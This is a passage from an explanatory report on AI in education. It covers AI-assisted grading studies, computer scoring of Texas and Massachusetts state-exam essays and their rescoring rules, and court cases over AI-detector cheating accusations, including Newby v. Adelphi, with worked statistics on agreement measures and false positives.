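| 150 (5%) | 20% | 30 | 120 | 99% |

If the teacher catches 60% of the errors, the average student still gets more than one wrong mark a year. In the last row, the software makes half as many errors, but the teacher checks so much less carefully that 120 wrong marks get through, as many as in the second row. The approval rate rises from 94% to 99%, so anyone who looked only at that rate would think grading had improved.

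### Political science courses that used GPT-4

A teacher can also do most of the human work before the AI grades anything. Heinrich, Baily and colleagues tested this in four university courses in 2023/24, with 271 students and 3,080 short answers (*AI-assisted grading and personalized feedback in large political science classes*, 2025). For each question, the instructor graded about ten randomly chosen answers by hand and wrote a comment on each. The instructions for GPT-4 included these examples, the question and the grading principles. GPT-4 then graded the remaining answers, about 88% of the total.

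The instructors explained the arrangement at the start of the semester, and any student could ask a person to regrade an answer, at the risk of losing points. Students made requests for only 1.41% of answers, and slightly more often for answers a person had graded. The only request that had any real effect concerned a human copy-and-paste error. Overall, the AI's marks fitted students' results on other questions about as well as the instructors' marks did, although this varied between courses. Students were slightly more likely to call the feedback helpful if a person had graded part of the test.

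This is good evidence that AI can extend an instructor's grading to a larger class, but it does not show how many marks were wrong, because the study did not compare the AI's marks with careful human marks for the same answers. Complaints are a poor substitute, since no student asked for a regrade because a mark was too high. Marks that are too high can still harm students. *The Effect of Transparency on Students' Perceptions of AI Graders* (Orgill, Rice and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which students were less likely to notice a grader's mistake when the mistake was accepting a wrong answer, and learned less as a result.

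In both the political science courses and Swanson's original set-up, AI marks could reach students without a teacher approving each one. But the political science students knew about the AI from the start and could take any mark to a person with the power to change it. That is closer to accountability than having a teacher approve everything on a review screen without reading it. It is safer for short answers than for a final essay that decides a degree.

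In the study by Hajizada and colleagues, instructors edited the rubric before grading, which took 15 to 30 minutes per assignment, and reviewed every score before release. One grading run for the whole class cost about $2.41, while grading by hand would have taken an estimated ten hours. The researchers did not measure how long the final review took, so it is unclear how much time the instructors saved.

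School teachers may get more from AI's written comments than from its scores. In *AI as a Teaching Partner*, Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues (2025) followed 21 teachers who tried an AI classroom platform for seven weeks. Teachers and students found the scores inconsistent or hard to understand and valued the written comments far more. The teachers used the AI for a first round of feedback and decided the final grades themselves. Some of the report's authors work for the platform's maker, which is a reason to be cautious about its favourable findings, but hardly about its criticism of the scores.

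### How teachers repair AI's mistakes in class

When AI feedback reaches students before the teacher has checked it, the teacher may have to undo its effects in the next lesson. Yin, Karumbaiah and colleagues call this work "pedagogical repair" in *When AI Breaks, Teachers Repair* (2026), which draws on eight focus groups with 26 schoolteachers in the US Midwest. Many of the problems the teachers discussed were ones they expected to face, but they described grading and feedback tools from direct experience.

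Some teachers had seen tools mark synonyms as wrong, penalise creative answers or misread a subtle argument, even with a detailed rubric. Sometimes the AI's advice contradicted the teacher's, and students asked why. The teachers then explained which comments to ignore, overrode some of the results and restated what they wanted from the work. One teacher said this made more work overall, because it meant correcting the AI's feedback as well as giving their own. A vendor that counts only the minutes spent on the review screen would miss this time.

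Changing the assignment can also be a repair. One teacher compared a student who had improved steadily through revision with another who kept high grades by handing in polished answers. The AI system could not tell them apart, but the teacher considered them to be at completely different stages. Teachers in the study proposed assignments that make drafts, revisions and explanations visible, which would also restore some of what is lost when AI sets the task, answers it and grades the answer.

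The focus groups show that the repairs depend heavily on the teacher knowing the students and seeing them again soon, so that a confused student has someone to ask. Focus groups cannot establish how often such failures happen or whether the repairs work.

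## Computer-scored essays in Texas and Massachusetts state exams

Since December 2023, an automated scoring engine has scored most written answers in Texas school exams. The engine is software trained on human-scored answers to predict the score a person would give. Massachusetts also scores essays by computer, and New Jersey adopted computer scoring for its state tests in 2026. A teacher who finds a misleading AI comment on a student's draft can correct it in the next lesson, but the people who score a state exam never meet the student. A wrong score is discovered only if the state's own checks find it or someone at the school reads the answer and objects.

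Texas students take the State of Texas Assessments of Academic Readiness (STAAR) in reading and writing every year from grade 3 to grade 8, and again in two high-school courses, English I and English II. Most students must pass both English exams to graduate, and schools must give extra instruction to anyone who fails a test, according to the Texas Education Agency's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2025). The agency, the state's education department, also uses the results to rate every school and district from A to F.

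### How an essay gets its score

The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*, a technical report on that year's reading and writing tests, gives the fullest account of the process. Each test contained two short answers and one essay. Two people read each essay, and each gives it 0 to 3 points for its ideas and 0 to 2 for its language conventions. The final score adds their marks together, so an essay can earn up to 6 points for ideas and 4 for conventions. An essay that gets no points for ideas also gets none for conventions.

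Cambium Assessment, which supplies the engine, first trained it on answers from earlier trial tests that people had scored. The engine measures features of the writing, such as sentence structure, spelling and paragraphing, along with features related to meaning. For each of the two marks, one model predicts the first human scorer's mark and another predicts the second's. The engine combines their probabilities and outputs the most likely total. Because it learns what counts as a good essay only from the scores people gave earlier ones, it can also pick up any habits those people shared.

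In April 2024 the engine scored every answer, and a set of rules then determined which ones people would score as well. For the 3.2 million essays, the result was this:

| Route | Share of essays | Source of the final score |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic zero under a fixed rule | 10.0% | Software |
| Random check | 9.0% | People |
| Unusual answer | 3.7% | Expert scorers |
| Low confidence | 16.5% | People |
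| All other essays | 60.8% | Engine |

An unusual answer might consist mostly of words that were not in the engine's training data, or be very short and still get points from the engine. The low-confidence route uses a separate estimate of how likely the engine's score is to match a person's. The agency sent the tenth of answers with the least certain scores to people.

A few days after testing closed, Cambium retrained the engine to reflect how students had written that year, a step the report nonetheless calls "in-window" work. For essays, the company used about 50,000 human-scored answers from the random check to retrain and test the engine, but only 2,515 came from English II. The retrained engine then rescored everything, and people scored any further answers that it flagged. The low-confidence share is well above a tenth because both versions of the engine could send an answer to a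 person.

People scored about 28% of the 9.69 million short answers and essays. They did not see the engine's score, so they could not defer to it as the Greek teachers did to marks labelled as AI. Their score became the official one. But for about seven in ten essays, no person approved the score before the student received it.

### Zeros that no person reads

The automatic zeros come from simple rules, not from the engine's prediction of quality. An essay gets zero if it is blank, has eight words or fewer, amounts to "I don't know", repeats the same text over and over, or is mainly in Spanish. It also gets zero if at least 80% of it exactly matches the reading passage, the question or the instructions. People score all written answers on the separate Spanish-language tests.

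These rules produced zeros for about 322,000 essays in spring 2024. Grade 3 had the highest rate, at 15.7%, or roughly 56,000 essays by eight- and nine-year-olds. In that grade, 9.6% of all essays were too short and 5.4% contained too much copied text.

Most of these zeros are probably right, since a person could hardly give points to a blank page or a six-word answer. The copying rule is more doubtful. An essay at the 2,300-character limit could be 80% copied and still contain 460 characters of the student's own writing, nearly the 475 allowed for a short answer. A person might give that part a point or two.

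The agency set the thresholds, so an identifiable public body can explain and change them. But it did not publish a test of the results. The random check and the accuracy figures both left out essays that received an automatic zero. Unless a school asked for a second look, nobody compared those 322,000 zeros with the scores a person would have given.

The agency has also considered extending the automatic zeros to answers made up largely of unfamiliar words, because human scorers gave nearly all of them zero. But in grade 3, about 3% of the 1,868 such essays earned at least one point for ideas, so some 50 children would have lost those points. Some of these children may well spell so irregularly that software cannot recognise words that a patient reader can.

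### What the agreement statistics measure

The agency judges the engine mainly by how closely its scores match human ones. The simplest measure is exact agreement, the percentage of answers to which two scorers give the same score. It treats a difference of one point and a difference of six points alike. Quadratic weighted kappa takes the size of the differences into account and compares them with what chance would produce:

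κ = 1 − [Σ (i − j)² Oᵢⱼ] ÷ [Σ (i − j)² Eᵢⱼ]

Here i is the human score and j is the engine's score. Oᵢⱼ is the share of essays that received this pair of scores, and Eᵢⱼ is the share expected if the engine's scores were randomly shuffled among the essays. Kappa is 1 if every score matches and 0 if the engine does no better than chance. Because the formula squares the differences, a three-point error counts nine times as much as a one-point error.

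Suppose a person and the engine score eight essays for ideas, from 0 to 6:

| Essay | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Engine | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 5 |

Four of the eight scores match, so exact agreement is 50%. The other four differ by one point, so the average squared difference is 4 ÷ 8 = 0.5. Pairing every human score with every engine score gives 64 combinations, with an average squared difference of 9.5. Kappa is therefore 1 − 0.5 ÷ 9.5, or about 0.95. That is excellent by the usual standards, although the engine scored half of the students differently than the person did.

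Kappa is so high here because the essays range from very weak to very strong, and the engine's errors are small compared with that range. If the essays had been more alike, with an average squared difference of only 2 between random pairs, the same four errors would have given a kappa of 0.75. A high kappa shows that the engine puts essays in roughly the right order, but an individual student's score can still be wrong, and a one-point error can be enough to make a student fail.

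### How closely the engine matched people

In the random sample of spring 2024 essays, the engine's summed scores matched the human scores exactly in 49.3% to 61.1% of cases, depending on the grade and on whether the score was for ideas or conventions. Kappa ranged from 0.81 to 0.92. Most mismatches were by a single point, but 7.0% to 12.9% of scores differed by at least two points. The sample also included essays that the engine scored with low confidence, so agreement was probably somewhat better among essays where the engine's score counted.

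For these summed scores, the agency required a kappa of at least 0.70 and a small difference between the human and computer averages. It set no minimum for exact agreement, because it had no pair of human summed scores to compare with. The scores for the eight essays in the example would have easily met both requirements.

Human scorers often disagree too. On the scale that a single scorer uses, two people gave the same mark to between 59.6% and 73.5% of essays. The engine's two models agreed with a person about as often, and usually slightly more. Much of the disagreement therefore seems to come from the difficulty of scoring essays consistently, whether a person or the engine does it. This supports the state's claim that the engine is about as reliable as a second human scorer, but it is also a reason not to treat a human's score or the engine's as exact.

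An early complaint concerned the first exams scored by computer, in December 2023, when an unusually large number of students got zero for their essays. State officials pointed to causes other than the engine, including the many students who were retaking the exam. In the spring 2024 random sample, the engine gave fewer zeros for ideas than people did in every grade. In grade 5, for example, it gave zero to 38% of essays, compared with 47% for people. This is evidence against the idea that the retrained engine gave too many zeros, but the figures exclude automatic zeros and cannot settle what happened in December.

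The agency compared results for girls and boys, for Black, Latino and White students, for students from poor families and for emergent bilingual students, who are still learning English. On essays, the engine met the agency's criteria in every group. On one English II short-answer question, it missed the limit for exact agreement by less than one percentage point among boys and among emergent bilingual students.

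The agency did not analyse results for students with disabilities separately. This is a serious omission, because the engine uses spelling and sentence structure to predict scores, and some disabilities affect these features. Good overall figures can hide a problem in a small group. If the engine matched human scorers only 40% of the time for 10% of students and 60% of the time for everyone else, the overall figure would still be 58%. Texas could separate out emergent bilingual students, so it could presumably have done the same for students in special education.

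### Why more rescores do not show who makes more errors

In a rescore, a person scores an answer again after the first result. Texas schools requested 2,758 rescores of written answers on the spring 2024 reading exams, 21,620 in 2025 and 64,489 in 2026, according to *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year* (Menchaca, 2026). The state raised more than 13,300 scores as a result of the 2026 requests. Computers had originally given 58% of those scores and people 42%.

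The growth in requests doesn't show that scoring got worse. Allison Matney, who directs the Texas Center for School Accountability, told Menchaca that superintendents had heard about the process from each other and from the press. The share of requests that succeeded fell from about 28% in the incomplete 2025 figures to about 21% in 2026, which is what we would expect if schools were submitting less obvious cases.

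The 58% is just as easy to misread. It could mean that computers make more mistakes, or that they make fewer, given that they score nearly three quarters of all answers. To compare the two, one would need to know how many of the 64,489 requests concerned computer scores. The following table shows what the results would mean under three assumptions:

| Assumed share of requests about computer scores | Computer scores raised | Human scores raised |
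|---|---|---|
| 72% | 17% | 31% |
| 58% | 21% | 21% |
| 50% | 24% | 17% |

Even the true share would not show whether people or the engine score more accurately. Schools choose which answers to submit, and the engine passes many of the most difficult ones to people, so human scorers get a harder set. The second scorer can also be wrong. In a fair comparison, several experts would each score a random sample of answers that already had both a human and an engine score, without seeing either score. The state already has such a sample from its random checks, but it treats the human score as correct.

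In September 2026, Texas corrected scores in 11 districts, which raised the ratings of nine campuses and five districts. Texas Public Radio (2026) reported that the corrections involved answers consisting of a number, a word or a short phrase, none of which the engine had scored.

### What happens when scores can only rise

Texas does not lower a score after a rescore, according to News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025). This protects students who complain, but it also means rescoring would raise many scores even if the first scorers had no bias.

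Suppose that each reading of an essay, by a person or by the engine, is right half the time, one point too low a quarter of the time and one point too high a quarter of the time. A rescore raises the score in two situations:

- The first reading was too low (25%) and the second was right or too high (75%). This happens in 18.75% of cases.
- The first reading was right (50%) and the second was too high (25%). This happens in 12.5% of cases.

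Together, that makes 31.25%. In another 31.25% of cases the second reading is lower than the first, but the student keeps the first score. Nearly a third of rescores therefore go up and none go down, although the readings are right on average. The rule also changes which errors remain:

| Score | Before the rescore | After the rescore |
|---|---|---|
| Too low | 25% | 6% |
| Right | 50% | 50% |
| Too high | 25% | 44% |

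In this example, rescoring doesn't increase the number of correct scores. It corrects some scores that were too low, but it also raises about as many correct scores too high. That may be worthwhile when a wrong fail harms a student more than a wrong pass, but schools that submit many essays for rescoring will gain points over schools that submit none.

In both 2025 and 2026, the Dallas school district got higher scores for about a third of the tests it submitted. This is not in itself evidence of bad scoring. The district also picks out tests whose scores seem too low, which should raise the share further.

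The 2025 results for grade 3 are much harder to explain this way. Scores rose for about 70% of the third-grade tests that schools across the state submitted, and for 85% of the roughly 450 from Dallas. In nearly 40% of the Dallas cases, the score rose by at least four points on a ten-point scale. Careful selection could explain a high success rate, but ordinary differences between two readers should rarely reach four points. Stephanie Elizalde, the Dallas superintendent, asked, "What happened in third grade?" Grade 3 had the most automatic zeros in 2024, so these are an obvious possible cause to check, but the published figures do not show whether they caused the 2025 changes.

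In the small Alpine district, 37% of the 79 tests submitted for rescoring received higher scores. The agency gave the superintendent, Michelle Rinehart, a general answer. It wrote that requests concerned both human and computer scores, and that the discrepancies reflected the variability of judging writing. That explanation is reasonable for a one-point change but inadequate for a four-point change, because accountability includes explaining the particular decision.

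### Who can afford to ask

A parent who doubts a score needs district staff to enter the rescore request, which must include a purchase order number, according to the Texas Education Agency's *Reporting Events*. The state charges the district $50 unless the score improves.

In 2026 Dallas submitted more than 5,100 reading tests for rescoring, and 34% received higher scores, according to the copy of Menchaca's article on the website of the San Antonio television station KSAT. At $50 each, the other 66% would have cost about $168,000, or roughly $97 for each test that improved. Along with the state's automatic rescores, the requests helped raise the ratings of five Dallas campuses, so the district could reasonably consider the money well spent.

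Ben Jones, principal of Thomas Jefferson High School in Dallas, said in a Dallas Morning News report republished by the News-Journal that parents at his school, most of whom have low incomes, were unlikely to risk the $50 fee. The district paid the fees instead. In 2025 it submitted tests by 59 of his students for rescoring. Scores rose on 22 of the tests, and seven students went from failing to passing. Some of them no longer needed a remedial class, and one could stay in the basketball team's training period. But the new scores arrived weeks after the school year ended, and until then those students believed they had failed.

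A student's chance of a rescore can also depend on whether it might help the school. The Northside district in San Antonio told KSAT that it had used "internal modeling" to identify campuses for additional requests. It submitted 60 tests, all from one campus, and three reached a higher performance level. The nearby North East district submitted none, after concluding that rescoring would not help its scores or ratings. Schertz-Cibolo-Universal City submitted 597, and 144 changed. Students with equally doubtful scores can therefore have very different chances of a rescore, depending on their district's budget and their school's rating.

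Automatic rescoring has removed part of this inequality. Since the December 2025 exams, people have rescored a student's essay for free if one more point would lift the student to the next of four performance levels, which range from "did not meet" to "masters" grade level (Texas Education Agency, 2026). Districts receive both the original and the new score for each of these essays. The Texas Education Agency's *House Bill 8 Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) explains that a new law does not require such rescoring until the 2027–28 school year.

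This rescoring directs human attention to the scores where one point matters most, and no one has to know about the process or pay for it. In Northside, it affected 23% of reading tests in grades 3 to 8. But the state doesn't rescore students who have just reached a level, even though a generous first reading may have put them there. It also misses large errors. A student who is four points short of passing may have deserved six more points on the essay, but the essay will be rescored only if someone notices and files a request. An official from one district told Menchaca that the district had requested rescoring for students who were two points short, since the state already covered those who were one point short.

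### The state's defence and the districts' lawsuit

The agency defends computer scoring mainly on cost and speed. Since 2023, state law has limited multiple-choice questions to 75% of the points on a test, which greatly increased the number of written answers. Students wrote about 15.8 million in 2024, and the law gave the state 21 days to report the results. The agency estimates that scoring everything by hand would take four to five times as many people and cost an extra $15 million to $20 million a year.

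If computers alone score about three quarters of those answers, this comes to between $1.30 and $1.70 for each one. An essay costs more to score than a one-sentence answer, and an individual rescore involves extra administration. But the $50 fee is still far above the average cost of having a person score an answer initially, so it probably does more to limit requests than to cover their cost.

Schools need results quickly because they use them to plan summer teaching and the next year's classes. But wrong scores can send students to remedial classes they do not need, and some Dallas students avoided this only because the district had asked for rescores. The new law deals with this problem partly by allowing more time for scoring, whether by people or computers. From 2027–28, when a different set of tests replaces STAAR, students will write their answers in the first half of April and take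 the rest of the end-of-year test in May.

Five districts, later joined by 28 others, sued to stop Texas from publishing school ratings based on the 2024 exams. They argued, among other things, that computer scoring was unreliable. In *Morath v. Pecos-Barstow-Toyah Independent School District* (2025), the Fifteenth Court of Appeals dismissed the case. State law does not specify whether a person or a machine should score the exams. It leaves reliability to an independent committee of testing experts, which had approved the tests. The court found that the education commissioner had acted within the law and was therefore immune from the suit.

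The districts had relied on school administrators who found the results strange, and on the high success rate of their rescore requests. The court wanted testimony from testing experts, and the districts offered none. Harvard professor Andrew Ho, one of the state's experts, testified that automated scoring did better than a second human reader would have. The court reasoned that the rescores show whether the engine and a person agree, but not necessarily which of them was "right".

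The court's reasoning is sound for a difference of one point. But to show that the scoring was faulty, the districts would have needed statewide data on essay scores and rescores, which the agency held. A dissenting judge would have allowed a limited search for such evidence, while the majority thought the districts had asked for far too much. The ruling settled who has the legal power to choose the scoring method, but not whether any particular student's score was right. Students still depend on the rescoring process for that.

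### The scoring error in Massachusetts

Massachusetts had a different problem in 2025. Computers gave incorrect scores to about 1,400 of some 750,000 essays in the state exams, and a teacher in Lowell noticed that something was wrong. One essay there had received a 0, but a human reader found that it deserved 6 out of 7. Two careful readers might differ by a point on an essay like this, so a six-point gap is too large to be a normal difference in judgment.

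The 1,400 essays made up 0.19% of the total. An error this rare hardly shows in the statistics Texas uses to monitor its engine. A random check of 10% of the essays would have included about 75,000, of which roughly 140 had wrong scores. Even if all 140 scores had been six points too low, the average would have fallen by only about 0.01 of a point. Exact agreement would have dropped by at most 0.2 percentage points, far less than the normal difference between exam questions.

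The same random check could have exposed the fault if someone had looked at individual essays instead of averages. Around 140 essays with a computer score of 0 and a human score of 5 or 6 would stand out in a list of the largest differences. A state could investigate every such case before releasing results, and look for other essays with the same fault. This would take little extra work, because people have already scored the essays in the check. Without this review, a student with a wrong zero depends on a teacher who reads the essay after the exam and has reason to doubt the score.

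## An AI-detector score as proof of cheating: Newby v. Adelphi University

Unlike a wrong exam score, a wrong result from an AI detector, software that estimates whether AI wrote a text, can damage a student's reputation for honesty as well as their marks. In November 2024 a professor at Adelphi University, on Long Island in New York, accused first-year student Orion Newby of handing in an AI-written essay. Turnitin's AI detector had given the essay a score of 100%. Newby sued the university. In *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ* (2026), the Supreme Court of Nassau County, a trial court, annulled the finding against him on 28 January 2026 without deciding who wrote the essay.

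### From the essay to the failed appeal

Newby is autistic and had joined Bridges, an Adelphi support programme for students with autism and related conditions. On 7 November he submitted an essay on Christianity and Islam, which he had worked on with a Bridges tutor. Ten days later the professor, who knew Newby was in the programme, gave it a zero. The two met on 20 November. The professor reported that Newby had admitted using Grammarly, a writing assistant with AI features, but Newby says he told the professor that a tutor had helped him with grammar.

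The professor filed a misconduct report the same day. He cited the Turnitin score and, according to the Long Island newspaper Newsday, wrote that the essay lacked the voice he associated with Newby "or any college student". Newby denied the charge in writing. His parents had run the essay through two other detectors, ZeroGPT and Grammarly's, and both put the chance that AI had written it at 0%.

On 3 December Adelphi's academic integrity officer notified Newby that the professor had "found you responsible" and ordered him to attend a plagiarism workshop. But the next day the professor emailed Newby that he had expected the officer's team to make its own decision. Newby appealed, and two days later the same officer rejected the appeal, writing that a group of faculty had reviewed the evidence and found it sufficient.

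The workshop was a mild penalty, but Newby could not have registered for classes without completing it, and a second offence could have led to expulsion. His mother told Newsday the family spent six figures on legal costs. Dagens PS's *Skolan sade att jag AI-fuskade*, a Swedish summary of an interview with Newby, puts the sum at more than $100,000, which few families could afford.

### What the court decided

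New York judges can annul a private university's misconduct decision if it was "arbitrary and capricious" or if the university did not substantially follow its own rules. A decision is arbitrary and capricious if it has no sound basis in reason or ignores the facts. Judges do not retry the case, and neither test requires them to determine whether the student cheated.

Judge Randy Sue Marber ruled against Adelphi on both the finding and the procedure. She held that the professor's email undermined the accusation, which left the finding "without valid basis and devoid of reason". Adelphi had also denied Newby an adviser of his choice, which its Student Bill of Rights promises. The integrity officer had not considered the two detector results in Newby's favour, and he had made the right to appeal meaningless by ruling on an appeal against his own decision. Adelphi argued that only its separate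 academic integrity code applied, but the judge disagreed.

She ordered Adelphi to clear Newby's record and cancel the sanction. The order does not mention the zero and does not grant the tuition refund Newby had also requested.

The procedural failings are much harder to dispute than the reasoning about the email. The email shows that the professor expected someone else to weigh the evidence, but it doesn't clearly show that he had changed his mind about the essay.

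Some reports credited the court with a finding it never made. CBS News' *Adelphi student Orion Newby sues over AI plagiarism accusation and wins* reported that the court found he had not used AI. Plagiarism Today's *Adelphi Student Wins AI Plagiarism Lawsuit* attributed the words "completely false" to the judge, although Newsday had quoted them as Newby's description of the allegation. The judge also did not rule that detectors are unreliable. She faulted the officer for ignoring two of them, but neither their results nor Turnitin's score proves whether Newby used AI.

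The same legal standard usually favours universities. In *Fisher v New York Univ* (2026), another New York trial court upheld the dismissal of a nursing student after the university concluded that someone else had taken his exams. Computer records supported that conclusion, and the university had followed its own procedure.

### What a detector's percentage means

A developer typically builds a detector by training software on many human and AI texts until it can tell most of them apart by their rhythm, vocabulary and sentence structure. Many detectors also measure how predictable each word is from the words before it, because language models tend to choose likely words. But a student's plain, careful writing is predictable too. In a plagiarism case, a professor can compare the essay with the copied source, whereas a detector provides only a judgment that the essay resembles other texts.

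Turnitin's percentage is the share of the assessed text that the software attributes to AI. A score of 100% means that it flagged all of that text, not that it is certain to be right. Dagens PS wrongly describes Newby's score as a 100% probability. Some other detectors do report a probability, but a university still cannot work out from it how many of its flagged students are innocent.

For that, the university needs to know how common AI-written essays are (*p*), what share of them the detector catches (*d*), and its false positive rate (*f*), which is the share of human-written essays that it wrongly flags. The chance that AI wrote a flagged essay is then:

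P(AI-written | flagged) = *pd* ÷ [*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*]

Suppose students submit 10,000 essays, of which AI wrote 10%, and the detector catches 80% of those. It correctly flags 800 essays and misses 200. If it wrongly flags 1% of the other 9,000, it also flags 90 innocent students. At 5%, it flags 450. The table repeats the calculation for a university where AI wrote only 2% of the essays:

| AI-written | False positive rate | Correct flags | Innocent students flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
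|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 800 | 90 | 90% |
| 10% | 5% | 800 | 450 | 64% |
| 2% | 1% | 160 | 98 | 62% |
| 2% | 5% | 160 | 490 | 25% |

The first and third rows describe the same detector, but a flag is much weaker evidence where cheating is rare. Universities have a stronger case for relying on a flag when cheating is common. If AI wrote 40% of the essays and the false positive rate were 1%, 98% of flags would be correct.

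Many universities decide misconduct cases on the balance of probabilities, so they need only find that cheating is more likely than not. In three of the four rows, a flag alone would meet that standard. But a university rarely knows how many of its students cheat or how often the detector errs on their kind of writing, so it cannot tell which row applies. Even in the first row, convicting on the score alone would punish 90 innocent students, who would have little way to rebut it.

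As with the Texas scoring engine, a good average may hide a problem in one group. Say 1,000 of the 10,000 essays come from students writing in a second language, and the detector wrongly flags 10% of their honest work but only 1% of everyone else's. If AI wrote 10% of the essays in each group, the overall false positive rate is 1.9%. But among the second-language writers, the detector flags 90 innocent students and only 80 who used AI.

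The risk also grows over the course of a degree. A student who submits 40 essays, each with an independent 1% chance of a false flag, has about a one-in-three chance of being falsely flagged at least once. In practice the errors are unlikely to be independent. People keep their writing style, so the same students may face suspicion repeatedly.

### How often detectors are wrong

In the best-known study of bias, from 2023, Stanford researchers tested seven detectors, which misclassified more than 61% of essays by non-native English writers as AI-generated but almost none by native writers. Aformeziem (2026), in *Catching the wrong students*, attributes the gap to shorter sentences, less varied vocabulary and fewer idioms, which detectors associate with AI. In another early evaluation, detectors recognised only 39.5% of unaltered AI text and a smaller share of disguised AI text. OpenAI withdrew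 its own detector in 2023 because of its low accuracy.

Those results describe products and AI models that have since changed. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), the economists Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas found that the best commercial detector they tested, Pangram, made almost no errors of either kind, while an open-source detector did far worse. They used texts such as news articles and reviews, not student essays, and did not test Turnitin. Their findings show that detection can work, but not how often Turnitin wrongly flags essays by students writing in a second language.

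Test results conflict for other reasons too. Short texts contain less evidence for the software to analyze, and students can edit AI text until it no longer looks typical. The vendor also has to set how suspicious a text must be before the software flags it. With a lower threshold, the software catches more AI writing but also flags more innocent people's work, so a detector can do very well on one measure and poorly on the other.

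Turnitin advertises accuracy of 96% or higher, depending on the amount and type of text, according to Newsday. Accuracy reflects both AI-written essays that the detector misses and human-written essays that it wrongly flags. In the example with 10% AI-written essays, a detector with 96% accuracy makes 400 mistakes. If it misses 200 AI-written essays, it also wrongly flags 200 essays by innocent students, a false positive rate of about 2.2%. Turnitin told Newsday that its detector should be one tool among several, and its chief product officer has also said that scores should not be the sole basis for misconduct proceedings.

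The evidence on autistic and other neurodivergent writers consists largely of individual cases, which can show that a problem exists but not how common it is. *AI and academic misconduct*, a summary from the Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA), the higher education ombudsman for England and Wales, describes one such case. An autistic student had already been cleared over one flagged essay when the same software flagged another. The university found misconduct the second time, then reversed its finding after the student complained to the OIA.

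Some universities have stopped using detectors. Aformeziem lists UCLA and UC San Diego in 2024, Waterloo in Canada in September 2025 and Curtin in Australia in January 2026. Australian Catholic University stopped using Turnitin's detector in March 2025. The Australian broadcaster ABC later reported that the university had recorded nearly 6,000 cases of alleged misconduct in 2024, about 90% of them related to AI. The university called the figures substantially overstated but said that it had dismissed about a quarter of all referrals after investigation, so many students had to answer accusations that it could not sustain. The share dismissed doesn't measure the detector's false positive rate, because staff also used other evidence and may have cleared guilty students or punished innocent ones.

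### An expulsion that the courts upheld

Five days after Newby's victory, the Minnesota Court of Appeals upheld the University of Minnesota's expulsion of Haishan Yang, a doctoral student in health economics. Yang had taken an exam in August 2024 that allowed course materials but banned AI. The graders thought his answers didn't resemble his earlier writing and noticed ideas that the course had not covered. They entered the exam questions into ChatGPT and found that its output closely matched his answers in examples and phrasing, according to the law firm LCW's summary, *Federal Court Upholds University's Disciplinary Process in AI Misconduct Case* (2025).

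The two universities handled the accusations very differently:

| | Newby, Adelphi | Yang, Minnesota |
|---|---|---|
| Main evidence | Turnitin score and the professor's judgment of style | ChatGPT comparison, graders' judgment, irrelevant sources and inconsistent explanations |
| Student's chance to respond | Meeting with the professor, then written objections | 35-page written defence, then a formal hearing with witnesses |
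| Adviser | No adviser of his choice | Advocate who could question witnesses |
| First decision | Integrity officer's notice, citing the professor | Five-member panel, unanimous |
| Appeal | Same officer | Vice provost |
| Penalty | Workshop | Expulsion |
| Court ruling | Finding annulled | Finding upheld |

Brown (2026) reports in *U of M expulsion over alleged AI cheating upheld on appeal* that the hearing panel did not rely on AI-detection evidence, although Yang complained that the university had submitted an AI-probability score. The appeals court found that the panel had substantial evidence and had followed the university's procedures, but it did not decide for itself whether Yang had used AI. In October 2025, a federal court had dismissed a separate lawsuit by Yang.

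So the student with the far harsher penalty lost, mainly because the university had given him a proper hearing. Its evidence could still have been wrong. The panel trusted the graders to recognise AI writing, but people who judge style also mistake human writing for AI, and universities seldom measure how often. A match with ChatGPT's output is also hard to interpret without knowing how closely honest students' answers match it. The graders would have had a stronger case if they had compared every student's exam answers with ChatGPT's.

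### A disability lawsuit without a detector score at its centre

In February 2026 a University of Michigan student with generalised anxiety disorder and obsessive-compulsive disorder sued the university over similar methods. Her instructor had accused her three times of using AI for course papers. According to CBS News' *University of Michigan student accused of using AI suing school*, the complaint alleges that he relied on his impression of her style and on comparisons with AI texts generated from her own outlines and content. If he did, the comparisons proved little, because a chatbot given a student's outline will produce something like her essay even if she wrote the essay herself.

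Her clinicians warned that a formal tone and meticulous structure, which the complaint links to her conditions, could look artificial. They also warned that live questioning could cause visible distress, which a panel might mistake for dishonesty. The university put her on disciplinary probation and told her to write a 1,000-word reflective essay. It then paused her appeal while a federal civil rights office considered her complaint to that office. The office dismissed it because she already had testing accommodations, but her lawsuit concerns the lack of adjustments in the misconduct process.

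In July a judge refused to let her sue under a pseudonym, as the law professor Eugene Volokh reported on a blog hosted by Reason. A student who wants a court to clear her name may have to make both the accusation and her diagnosis public. Dorsey (2026) reports in *U. Mich. Student's AI Bias Claims Survive In Part* that the judge allowed her disability discrimination claims to proceed on 9 November. No court has yet decided whether her allegations are true, but they suggest that a university could stop using its detector and still accuse students because of their writing style.

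### What a fair procedure contains

The OIA's *Casework note* offers the most practical guidance. It puts the burden of proof on the university, which should explain the allegation in writing and disclose all relevant evidence, including the detector's report, early enough for the student to respond. In the autistic student's case, the panel had compared the essay with the student's earlier work without sharing all of that work, so the student could not explain differences they had not been shown.

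A hearing should examine how the student produced the essay. The OIA recommends asking for notes and drafts, and using any oral examination to test whether the student understands the content. The time since the student wrote the work also matters. One international student failed such an examination and complained to the OIA that the long delay had affected their recall. The panel also needs an accurate record. In another case, a university claimed that an international student had admitted using AI to translate and paraphrase, but the transcript showed that the student had only mentioned using Google to find synonyms. The OIA partly upheld that complaint, though it accepted a separate finding that someone else had given the student too much help.

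Invented references are usually better evidence than a score, because both sides can check whether a source exists. In a Massachusetts school case from 2024, a student's history assignment cited non-existent books, and a federal court backed the school in a preliminary ruling. But institutions still need to discuss false references with the student. A postgraduate accused over such references told the OIA that they had mixed up their many sources, and supplied the correct ones along with earlier drafts. The university had not explained why it was not persuaded, and agreed to reconsider the case.

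LCW's *Court Rules That University Must Expunge Record For Student* (2026) draws the lesson from Newby's case that appeals at private schools in California must go to someone who took no part in the first decision. That person also needs written reasons for the first decision, since otherwise they can only repeat it or start again.

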